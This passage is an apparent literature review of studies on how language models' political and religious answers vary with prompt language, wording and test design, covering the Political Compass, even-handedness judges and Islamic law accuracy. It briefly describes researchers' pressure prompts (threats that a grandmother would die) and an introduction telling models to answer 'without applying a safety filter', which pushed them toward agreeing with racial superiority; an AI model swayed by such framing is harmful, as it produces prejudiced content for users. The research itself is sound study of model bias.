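
All 11 models showed much the same pattern. Amayuelas and colleagues predicted each model's neutral points for every language and topic from the average of the other ten models. The mean correlation between prediction and result was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match, and individual models ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. When they shuffled the language labels, the mean correlation fell to zero. They calculate that the original mean would be about 0.9 without the noise from having only ten passages per cell.

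One possible reason is that all the models learned from similar text in each language. Another is that they all received the same translated requests. Amayuelas and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate the phrases from English and used a single translation for each language. If the Japanese word for "opposing" were milder than the English one, all 11 models might write milder cases against every position, which would shift the Japanese neutral point in all of them.

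Other models checked the 1,770 translated phrases, and the one that graded them gave 88.9% its top mark. Two separate kinds of check agreed in flagging 124 phrases, 94 of them stance words such as "supporting" or "critical of". This is worrying because the stance words define the two sides. The grading model marked 29 of the 225 stance words as possibly indicating the wrong side, and people have not finished checking them.

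The researchers also estimated that swapping one neutral word for another, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16 units. Changing the language moved it by 0.28, and changing the model by 0.09. Language had more effect than one synonym, but less than twice as much, and a new translation would change several phrases at once.

Three people rated neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing the probe's scores. For individual passages, their ratings correlated with the probe's scores at between 0.31 and 0.37. By comparison, the ratings of the two people who read the English passages correlated with each other at 0.64. When the researchers averaged across the passages on each topic, the correlation with the probe rose to between 0.51 and 0.77.

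This shows that people and the probe roughly agree, within a language, about which topics get more favourable treatment. It doesn't test the main finding, that the same topic gets different treatment in different languages. Nor did anyone rate the languages with the most striking gaps. The widest gap was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy, and the researchers also highlight one between Chinese and Portuguese on public transport. The public transport example is weaker still because some of the requests for the "against" side ask for a news article "opposing urban mobility", a position few people hold.

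### Unequal help for the two sides

Amayuelas and colleagues also used Anthropic's test for unequal help. Their LLM judge (a model that grades other models' work) was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which graded 12,318 pairs of passages, each with one passage for a position and one against it.

It marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. These were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. When a pair was uneven, the "for" side got more help 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. On those three topics, "for" means supporting gender policies, migration and environmental policies, which are left-wing causes in many countries. Models also hedged more when arguing against a position and refused to do so nearly three times as often as they refused to argue for one, although three models produced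 84% of all refusals.

Every model was least even-handed on the same three topics, but overall scores varied widely. Aya Expanse, an open model from the Canadian company Cohere, was even-handed in 69% of pairs, and Mistral Large in 99%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.6% when it judged its own passages, but two other judges rated them at least as highly.

The 14.5% figure is less reliable than the ranking of topics. On a smaller set of pairs, Gemini graded 85.9% as even-handed and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini graded 97.2%, but the judges agreed about which topics were worst and which side got more help. The researchers checked a small sample of the judges' disagreements by hand but did not compare the grades with those of human raters.

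### American and Chinese issues in two languages

Changing the language of a request shifts models' answers in a clearer political direction when the two languages belong to rival countries. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) drew 60 issues, 30 related to each country, from 13,374 news articles in American and Chinese outlets. They put each issue into 100 everyday writing requests, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", with three framings, in English and Chinese, which produced 36,000 prompts. Four models each answered every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the answers on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". Lim and Röttger had first checked its classifications against 500 answers labelled by people.

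The table combines the two favourable grades into one category and the two critical grades into another. In each pair of percentages, the first is for English and the second for Chinese.

| Model | China issues: favourable | China issues: critical | US-related issues: favourable | US-related issues: critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11 → 31 | 33 → 18 | 22 → 27 | 11 → 8 |
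| Llama 3.3 (US) | 12 → 22 | 40 → 33 | 21 → 24 | 18 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16 → 38 | 34 → 15 | 14 → 17 | 19 → 30 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 13 → 39 | 27 → 11 | 13 → 14 | 19 → 30 |

On issues related to China, all four models were more favourable and less critical in Chinese. This also counts against Luo's claim that language models always follow Anglo-American perspectives by default, because even the two American models' answers changed a lot in Chinese.

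Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the US, but the table's totals only partly support the claim about the US. When prompted in Chinese, the two Chinese models became more critical on US-related issues, while the two American models became slightly less so. The totals are also hard to interpret because the grades record stance on an issue, not on a country. For example, the US-related issues include China's report on American human rights, so a text that praises the report counts as favourable even if it criticises the US.

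Lim and Röttger measured the effects of language and of the developer's country with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same mix of stances and grows as the mixes become more different. The average was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. Language again had the larger effect, but it was nowhere near five times as large. Lim and Röttger graded every model on the same scale, so their method was more likely than Amayuelas and colleagues' to detect differences between models.

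In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had models assess political figures in six languages. They found that a model's region of origin and the language it was used in often shifted its assessments in the same direction. Models from different geopolitical blocs differed in broadly the same way as answers in those blocs' main languages, so the gap between blocs was wider when each model answered in its own region's language.

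### One Ukrainian statement, analysed twice

In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 to analyze a statement from May 2019, using equivalent questions in Russian and Ukrainian. In the statement, Ukrainian campaign groups and think tanks set out "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The two answers agreed on the facts, including who had signed the statement and that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote.

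They judged those facts differently. In Russian, ChatGPT called the statement a "manifesto of limited sovereignty of the elected authority" and its signatories a "quasi-elite" whose influence did not rest on elections. In Ukrainian, it called the statement a "political declaration of conditions of loyalty" and the signatories a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite". It described the groups' role as "ideological supervision" in Russian and called them watchdogs in Ukrainian. Smirnov links the Russian wording to Russian state discourse and the Ukrainian wording to Western liberal political science.

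The two answers do differ, but less than Smirnov suggests. The Ukrainian answer also said that the signatories wanted to preserve their own role in politics, and both answers said that the statement was not an ordinary appeal from civil society.

The bigger weakness is that Smirnov held only one conversation in each language. Wording accounts for so much of the variation in Amayuelas and colleagues' results that two conversations can't establish that the language caused the difference. Smirnov acknowledges that chance could explain part of it, but concludes that prompting language alone can produce different ideological orientations. The study is best read as an example of what such a difference could look like.

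Other evidence about Russian is mixed. The Kyiv Independent reported that DeepSeek used Kremlin terminology in 29% of its Russian-language answers, such as "special military operation" for the 2022 invasion. But *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a comparison of open models on disputed claims about the war, found no general shift towards Moscow's position in Google's Gemma. When asked in Russian with expert-style prompts, Gemma gave the Ukrainian position an average of 70% support. The exception was a question about whether Ukrainians and Russians are distinct nations, where support fell to 35%.

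### What questionnaires show

Many researchers give models a political questionnaire instead of asking them to write. They usually choose the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores the respondent from −10 to +10 on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Critics have serious objections to such questionnaires, but the format makes it easy to test many languages.

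*Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) gave the test to 15 models in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries, and also told the models to take on different nationalities. Language strongly influenced the results. A later review, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), reports that changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as widely as changing its assigned nationality. But the 2025 study used machine translations, so some of the spread may come from the translated statements.

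Levy Yeyati and colleagues tackled this problem directly. They gave the test to five models in English, Spanish and French, using the official version in each language, and repeated it four times. These are the scores on the economic scale, where lower means further left:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
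| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

From one generation to the next, OpenAI's three models move from near the economic centre to well on the left when tested in French, but their position doesn't appear to change in English. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues ranked models in pairs, four or five of the ten pairs changed order between English and each of the other languages, although some of those models were nearly tied to begin with.

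They then repeated the test with new Spanish and French translations from DeepL, a translation program. DeepL worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently from the official version, but 12 of the 13 most robust differences between languages kept their direction and remained robust. This is the best evidence that language differences aren't merely due to how the statements were translated. It doesn't rule out problems with Amayuelas and colleagues' translations, which cover different phrases in many more languages.

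### The contrary result from Western Europe

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached a very different conclusion. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters to parties by asking their views on current policies. They put the statements to 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, with many variations in wording, and kept only the six models whose answers stayed reasonably stable.

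Overall, the models' political positions did not differ significantly between English and any of the other four languages. The researchers also looked at eight policy issues separately and found few differences between languages. The clearest was on environmental protection, which models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Positions varied much more between models than between languages.

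Matching answers might still have been a coincidence, so Weeber and colleagues trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1, on English text alone to change the political opinions they expressed. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two possible answers to the same prompt and trains it to prefer one. The prompts contained statements from English-language party manifestos. To move a model to the right, the researchers trained it to prefer agreeing with right-wing statements and disagreeing with left-wing ones, and they did the opposite to move it to the left.

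English training shifted the models' answers by almost the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages after training was in the right-trained Llama, on the welfare state. If the models held separate opinions in each language, the training would have changed mainly their English answers. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the models' opinions themselves and measured the effect in each language.

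Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only two small models, used only English training data and tested only widely used Western languages. They also had the trained models write opinionated summaries, which shifted in the expected direction, but they didn't break those results down by language.

### Why the studies disagree

The evidence suggests that models' political positions differ even among Western European languages, not just between those and more distant languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found large shifts between English and French. In Amayuelas and colleagues' published averages, positions vary almost as much across English, French, German and Spanish as across all 16 languages studied. The typical spread within a topic (the standard deviation) is about 0.26 for the four languages and about 0.27 for all 16.

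Model size is a more plausible explanation, because Weeber and colleagues mostly tested small models. Helwe and colleagues found that smaller models had more stable positions across prompts. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models in 14 languages and found that more pairs of languages differed significantly in the larger models.

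But a small model that barely understands the statements in the Political Compass Test may look like a consistent moderate in every language. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out how the test calculates its scores and showed that random guessing puts a model at the centre on average. Weeber and colleagues largely avoided this problem by dropping unstable models, and most of the models they kept leaned left.

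Model size doesn't predict the results of the other studies well either. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, shifted most between languages. In Amayuelas and colleagues' data, language explained 8.0% of the variance for Mistral Small and 7.2% for Mistral Large.

The choice of test explains more. Weeber and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in English, Spanish and French, as did Levy Yeyati and colleagues. The model moved almost five points to the right in French on the Political Compass, but showed only a few differences between languages on the voting advice statements. The two groups may have used different releases of the model, but their methods also differed. Weeber and colleagues reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, so a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" would not have shown up. They also averaged over many wordings, which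 removes some accidental differences, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a single wording in their main test.

Averaging over topics also hides differences. When answers in a language lean left on one issue and right on another, the overall score hardly changes, so Weeber and colleagues' finding of no overall difference fits well with the 1% share for language alone in Amayuelas and colleagues' results. The two studies still conflict on particular topics. Weeber and colleagues found more support for environmental protection in German and Spanish than in English, while Amayuelas and colleagues found that neutral passages were closer to the case for environmental policies in English than in German or Spanish. Agreeing with a statement and writing a neutral article are different tasks, so results from one may not hold for the other.

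The training experiment is easier to reconcile with the other findings. Suppose a model's score on migration is −0.4 in English and +0.4 in French, and training in English lowers both by 0.3. The scores become −0.7 and +0.1, so the training has carried over completely to French, but the gap is still 0.8. Debevc and colleagues similarly describe their own results from 14 languages as drift in the scores rather than a separate way of reasoning for each culture. A developer who adjusts a model's politics and tests it only in English may therefore also be changing its answers in French, without anyone having checked what political position those answers took before.

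## Do answers about religions change with language and tradition?

Language affects how well models answer questions about Islamic law. Six models gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic than in English. It is much less clear whether models answer "What is Buddhism?" differently in Thai than in English, because few researchers have asked models to define a religion in several languages. Most of the research is about stereotypes of believers, such as whether a model links Muslims with violence. Even the literature on religious bias is scant, according to *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a paper on religion in AI financial advice.

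### Beliefs, believers and point of view

Some studies test how a model describes a religion's beliefs and practices, for example whether it gets a rule about prayer right. Others test what it associates with the religion's followers. A few test whether it writes as a member of a tradition or as an outsider. Results on one of these are weak evidence about the others, because a model could summarise the Five Pillars of Islam perfectly and still make the Muslim character in a story the terrorist.

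Point of view is the least familiar of the three, so take two invented answers to "What is karma?":

- Answer A: "Karma is a concept in Hinduism, Buddhism and other Indian religions. Followers believe that a person's intentional actions shape what happens to them later, in this life or another."
- Answer B: "Karma is what we carry from our past deeds. If you are suffering now, be generous, keep the precepts and dedicate the merit to those you have harmed."

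Answer A describes karma from the outside, with the words "followers believe". Answer B is written as if by one Buddhist to another, and includes advice on how to act. Luo and colleagues found both kinds of page in Google's results for karma, and advice was more common in Asian languages. Point of view and advice don't always go together, though, since a believer can give a dry definition and an outsider can explain what a Buddhist would do.

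*Modeling the Sacred* (2024), a paper on religious texts in language technology, traces this distinction to linguistics in the 1950s. Research from the perspective of a culture's own people is called "emic", and research from an outsider's is called "etic". Neither perspective is automatically fairer. Answer A suits a student writing an essay, but a practising Buddhist may find it cold. Answer B is written as if the reader were Buddhist, which would be a mistake with a Thai-speaking Muslim.

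### Islamic rulings in English and Arabic

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on descriptions. It tested six models with the same questions about Islamic law in English and Arabic. Sunni Muslims have four main schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), which sometimes give different rulings on the same act. One question concerns the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, which the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe but the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not.

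Atif and colleagues took 120 questions from an Arabic encyclopedia of Islamic law and recorded each school's answer, which gave 480 question-and-answer pairs per language. GPT-4o drafted the pairs and translated them into English, and people checked both. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers as fully correct, partly correct or wrong:

| Model | Fully correct, English | Fully correct, Arabic | Wrong, English | Wrong, Arabic |
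| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% | 16% | 23% |
| Fanar | 37% | 28% | 26% | 24% |
| Allam | 24% | 9% | 40% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 | 24% | 6% | 38% | 58% |
| Aya Expanse | 15% | 7% | 39% | 47% |

Every model gave fully correct answers less often in Arabic, including Fanar and Allam, which their developers built with Arabic in mind. This surprised the researchers because the source material was in Arabic.

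But for GPT-4o and Fanar, nearly all of the answers that were no longer correct became partly correct rather than wrong. Atif and colleagues admit that an answer could be graded partly correct just for adding relevant information that the question hadn't asked for. If GPT-4o gives longer answers in Arabic, that may explain some of its apparent decline. Length can't explain Gemma 2's decline, because its wrong answers rose from 38% to 58%.

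In English, GPT-4o was also more accurate on some schools than others. It was fully correct on 56% of Hanafi rulings but only 37% of Maliki ones. In Arabic, the figures were 30% and 26%. Atif and colleagues suspect the gap exists because the web has more Hanafi material. Their own process may also have contributed, because they knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed problems.

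The language also affected whether a model answered. For a tenth of the questions, the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if they had any doubt. Gemini then declined 90% of the time in Arabic and 20% in English. Someone asking Gemini in Arabic would have received fewer errors but hardly any information.

In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) tested writing closer to the kind of explanation that a conceptual question calls for. They had three systems write on prompts taken from Islamic blogs, and automated graders scored the results out of 5. GPT-4o got 3.93 for Islamic accuracy and 3.38 for citations, while Fanar got 2.76 and 1.82. Ansari AI, the third system, scored slightly below GPT-4o on both. These scores compare systems and don't show how answers change with language.

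### When a different answer is also a correct one

One objection to this line of research is that religions themselves differ from place to place. Vietnamese Buddhism is mainly Mahayana and Thai Buddhism mainly Theravada, so a chatbot may be right to say more about Amitabha Buddha in Vietnamese than in Thai. A model that gave the same worldwide summary in every language would be consistent, but it could describe a form of the religion that few of its readers practise.

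The objection holds for a broad question such as "What is Buddhism?", but not for Atif and colleagues' test, which compared each answer with the ruling of a particular school. The Maliki ruling on a funeral prayer is the same whether someone asks about it in English or Arabic. Researchers could test other religions the same way, for example by asking in Thai and English what karma means in Theravada Buddhism and comparing the answers.

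Language is also a poor guide to which version of a religion a person follows. Morocco is traditionally Maliki and Saudi Arabia Hanbali, and people in both countries ask questions in Arabic. In an example from *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), the Maliki school recommends praying the five daily prayers in a group, while the Hanbali school considers it an individual duty. The Shafi'i school considers it a communal duty, which is met if enough members of the community do it. A chatbot that knows only that the question is in Arabic can't tell which ruling the person needs.

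Abdelaal and colleagues tested which school of Islamic law models follow when the question doesn't name one. They wrote 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic that ask for the ruling on a topic. Each of the four options is the correct ruling of a different school, so a model with no preference would pick each school about 25% of the time. Of the 26 models they tested, Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models specialised in Arabic chose the Hanafi one 32% to 33% of the time. They suggest that this Hanafi preference comes from training data from the Gulf, but the Hanbali and Maliki schools are more established in most Gulf states.

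Abdelaal and colleagues report that, after correcting for the number of models, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a reliable preference, with a chi-squared value of 16. (Chi-squared measures how far a set of counts departs from an even split.) But if GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling on 35.6% of 800 questions, it did so about 285 times, compared with the 200 expected from an even split. That implies a chi-squared value of at least 48, well above the roughly 15 needed to count as reliable. Either GPT-5.1 gave far fewer than 800 valid answers, or one of the reported figures is wrong.

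The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't give the best answer, which is that the schools disagree. A chatbot can say so, and if it did, a preference for one school would do much less harm. The test covers only Sunni law and leaves out the Shia schools.

### What models associate with believers

The first substantial research on religion in language models examined how they associate religious groups with violence. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, complete sentences about religious groups. About 65% of the completions about Muslims were violent by a keyword count, according to *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022). Christians had the next-highest rate, at around 15%.

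OpenAI then trained a version called InstructGPT to produce less biased and less toxic text. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found few violent completions in it and only a weak bias against Muslims. But when they replaced the name of the religion with names common among its followers, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. ChatGPT, the newer product, showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT with either kind of prompt. These results are three years old and don't describe the models people use in late 2026.

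Newer tests in other languages find different stereotypes. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) reports a stereotype test of six models in English, Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian. In every model, religious bias scores were markedly higher in Thai and Indonesian than in the other three languages. The six included older models such as mBERT, which is not used as a chatbot.

*Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) examined open-ended text, including to-do lists, in South Asian languages. Its bias scores were higher for Hindu identities than for Muslim ones, the reverse of earlier results in English. The scores come from a list of words chosen to detect South Asian biases, and they rise when a model associates Hindu women with domestic life. A model could do that and also associate Muslims with violence, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

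Changing the language does not always change the result. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* describes a 2024 experiment in which models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian alike.

The largest recent comparison of religions, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), tested the advice models give about changing religion. In each prompt, a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. The study covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, on 20 models. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

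For each religion, the researchers compared the average rating for joining with the average for leaving. A model that averaged 5 for joining Sikhism and 3 for leaving it, for example, favoured Sikhism by 2 points. Across the 20 models, Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs were favoured, and atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses were disfavoured. Muslims were in neither group. The favoured religions varied by model, and Grok 4.20's ratings were the most uneven. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion to any religion, while most others encouraged it.

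Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some religions do not accept converts and a model's answer may correctly reflect that. This is a reasonable explanation for advice about joining a religion, but it does less to explain why answers would be more supportive of leaving atheism than of leaving Catholicism. The prompts were in English, so the study doesn't show whether a model would give the same advice in Hindi.

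### Neutral writing about religion in 16 languages

Amayuelas and colleagues included religion among their 14 topics, and measured where a model's neutral passages fell between its own cases for and against "religious belief and practice". The requests covered secularism, faith in daily life, religious institutions, relations between faiths, and religion and the state. They didn't name any particular religion. These are the scores for nine of the 16 languages, where zero is the average for the topic and a plus sign means closer to the case for religion:

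| Turkish | Thai | Indonesian | Arabic | English | Hindi | Spanish | Chinese | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.33 | +0.36 | +0.37 |

The gap between Turkish and Russian is 0.81, about half the widest gap on democracy. The order of the languages is odd if the scores are meant to reflect local attitudes. Religion is a large part of public life in Thailand and Indonesia, yet the neutral passages in Thai and Indonesian are closer to the case against religion than the Chinese ones are. Religion was also one of the topics on which the scores didn't reliably match the World Values Survey.

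One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the models write a milder case against religion in some languages, which would lower the score even if the neutral passages were the same. Indonesia punishes blasphemy, so text that attacks religion may be rarer and milder in Indonesian than in Russian.

Leaving religion out of an answer can also be a form of bias. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions, such as how to practise forgiveness, and checked whether the answers mentioned religion. Even a passing reference to prayer or meditation earned full marks. The models mentioned religion less often than Americans in a survey expected, especially on practical matters such as grief and marriage. However, the researchers chose the 150 questions with the largest mismatches from a pool of 343, so the size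 of the shortfall is a poor guide to how models answer ordinary questions.

### Speaking from inside or outside

*InsideOut* (2025), a study of interview scripts written by models, defines insider–outsider bias as an unfair tendency to adopt the perspectives of certain cultures by default. A chatbot that described Christianity as "our faith" and Hinduism as "their beliefs" would be biased under this definition, even if every fact in both answers were correct.

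In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small open models about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums devoted to seven countries, including India, Turkey and the United States. They used a judge model to decide whether each answer was written in an insider's voice. All three models mostly answered as outsiders, although Ministral used an insider's voice about 11 percentage points more often than Llama or Gemma. Insider answers were more likely to sound empathetic, perhaps partly because the judge treated words such as "I" and "we" as signs of both.

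The study's detailed comparisons cover only each country's three most common question categories, and religious belief, one of 19 categories, was not in the top three for any country. Nearly all the answers were in English. Repeating the test in Thai or Arabic would be difficult because, as Pawar and colleagues warn, a judge model may mistake the use of another language for an insider's point of view.

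## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

A small change in wording can change a single answer from agreement to disagreement, but averages over many questions and wordings vary much less. Most models score on the left in political questionnaires however researchers phrase the statements, though a model's exact score and its rank among other models often depend on the questionnaire.

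### Five questions about socialism

Some rewordings ask for something different, so the answer ought to change. Here are five ways to ask a chatbot about socialism.

The answer to a descriptive question like "What is socialism?" shows which features the model treats as essential, such as public ownership or equality, and which it leaves out. It doesn't show whether the model would defend socialism, and nobody can score it on a left–right scale without first deciding what a fair definition would be.

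The question "Is socialism good?" tests whether a model will give a verdict or set out both cases. The verdict is harder to interpret, because a "no" could refer to Soviet central planning or to a generous welfare state, which some people also call socialist.

The question "What are the drawbacks of socialism?" assumes that there are some, so a list of drawbacks shows only that the model did as the user asked. Comparing that list with the model's answers about the benefits of socialism or the drawbacks of capitalism is more informative. If the model adds a rebuttal to one list but not the other, that is some evidence of a political lean.

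Researchers can score responses to an agree-or-disagree statement, such as "Socialism is fairer than capitalism", and compare the scores across thousands of prompts, but the scores don't show the reasons behind the responses. "Disagree" might mean that capitalism is fairer, that neither is fairer, or that the statement is too vague to accept.

The prompt "Write an essay arguing for socialism" tests whether the model will help and how well. An enthusiastic essay doesn't show that the model favours socialism, because the user asked for an argument in its favour. To detect bias, researchers have to compare it with the model's essay for the other side, as Anthropic does in its test of even-handedness.

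A model could therefore give a different answer to each of the five questions without contradicting itself. Paraphrases are a better test of inconsistency because their meaning stays the same. For example, a model is inconsistent if it agrees with a statement when someone asks for its "view" but disagrees when they ask for its "opinion".

### How the Political Compass Test places a model

Most of this research uses agree-or-disagree statements, especially the 62 in the Political Compass Test, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The test's statements cover six topics, from the economy to religion and sex.

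Each answer earns positive or negative points. The test's website doesn't publish these points, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers and inferred them from the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one. The remaining statement, about restricting monopolies, affects neither score.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues convert points into scores with a formula from earlier research:

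economic score = (sum of economic points) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social points) / 19.5 + 2.41

In English, for example, GPT-4o's economic answers add up to about −48.5 points. Dividing by 8 and adding 0.38 gives a score of −5.68, which is well to the left.

Because there are so few economic statements, changing one economic answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social answer. A model's score can therefore shift by several points if its answers to three or four economic statements change, even if all its other answers stay the same.

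The test also handles repetitive answers badly. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the economic statements and right-wing on the other nine, so a model that always picks "strongly disagree" lands in the economic centre. The social statements are split 12 to 31, and Debevc and colleagues calculate that the same model would land 4.36 points from the social centre. It would appear to have firm views on authority even though it gave every statement the same answer.

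### The 2024 case against forced choices

The best-known criticism of the test is Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues' *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found 12 papers that had used the test on language models, ten of which worded their prompts to make the model pick one of the four options.

Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the same options without requiring them to choose one. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model gave one only 76% of the time. Of 100 unusable answers that the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 argued both sides, and only 6 were refusals to answer. Forcing a choice removes these responses, including the balanced answers that many users would want.

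The researchers also tried increasingly forceful prompts to make the models choose an answer. The last one warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but the two GPT-4 models still gave almost no usable answers.

Researchers tested paraphrases on the two models that complied best, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its overall position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where the first number is the economic score. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Even so, both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten paraphrases.

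In the last experiment, the two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in its writing. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This one-sided pattern looks more like a general tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree in writing, than evidence of hidden opinions. The written answers were also partly constrained, because the prompts told the models to take a clear stance.

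These models are now very old, but the recommendations hold up well. Röttger and colleagues advised researchers to use realistic tasks, test many wordings, and limit their claims to the setting they had tested. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still defends the test, arguing that it makes large comparisons practical and citing earlier research in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. The two positions are compatible, because a test can correctly show which way a model leans but be unreliable about how far.

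Surveys work even less well on base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes research in which base models' answers varied too much with the wording of the questions to reveal any bias.

### Three hundred versions of the same test

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues followed the advice to test many wordings. They tested eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, in 14 languages. They also varied the instructions, the introduction to the test, the answer labels (such as letters or numbers) and the order of the options. Testing every combination would have taken far too long, so they sampled 300 for each condition so that every setting got a roughly equal share. Each language, for example, came up about 21 times.

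In the main experiment, the researchers calculated each model's expected score from the probabilities it assigned to the four answers, instead of having it write a response. This removes the randomness of word choice, so any remaining differences come from the set-up.

Language was one of the most influential settings, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instructions and answer labels also affected scores. Telling a model which side to take changes its scores much more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −2.73 on the economic axis by default, +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire, and −7.42 when told to answer as a Marxist.

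When told to be a centrist, the largest Gemma model mostly kept the same positions but expressed them more mildly. It chose one of the two "strongly" options on 21% of economic statements, down from 61% by default, while the share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%. In the smallest Gemma model, only about half the answers pointed left, as they would if it had been guessing.

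One of the introductions included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote a reply before choosing an option, this introduction moved the social scores of all 12 versions tested 0.6 to 3.1 points in the authoritarian direction. On a statement about racial superiority, the average answer moved 1.3 steps towards agreement on the four-step scale. A milder version of this effect occurs with "What are the drawbacks of socialism?", which also gives the model a premise to accept.

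Comparing models that chose an option directly with models that wrote a reply first gave a less certain result. Writing a reply first moved the models 0.65 points left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no change, partly because only 12 set-ups per model matched exactly. In the 2024 experiment, free writing had mostly moved economic answers to the right. So there is no good reason to think that forced choices generally make models look more left-wing than they are.

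### English and Spanish versions of the test

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also checked whether the gaps they found between languages remained after rewording. They used DeepL to translate each version of the test into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English statements and 57 of the Spanish ones. The table shows the gap between each model's economic scores in Spanish and English. A plus sign means the model was further right in Spanish.

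| Model | Official Spanish | DeepL Spanish | Both languages reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

A new Spanish translation made little difference, but rewording both versions changed the result for four of the five models. GPT-3.5's shift to the right disappeared. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 2.5 had shown almost no gap, but were now clearly further left in Spanish. Mistral Large gave much the same result each time.

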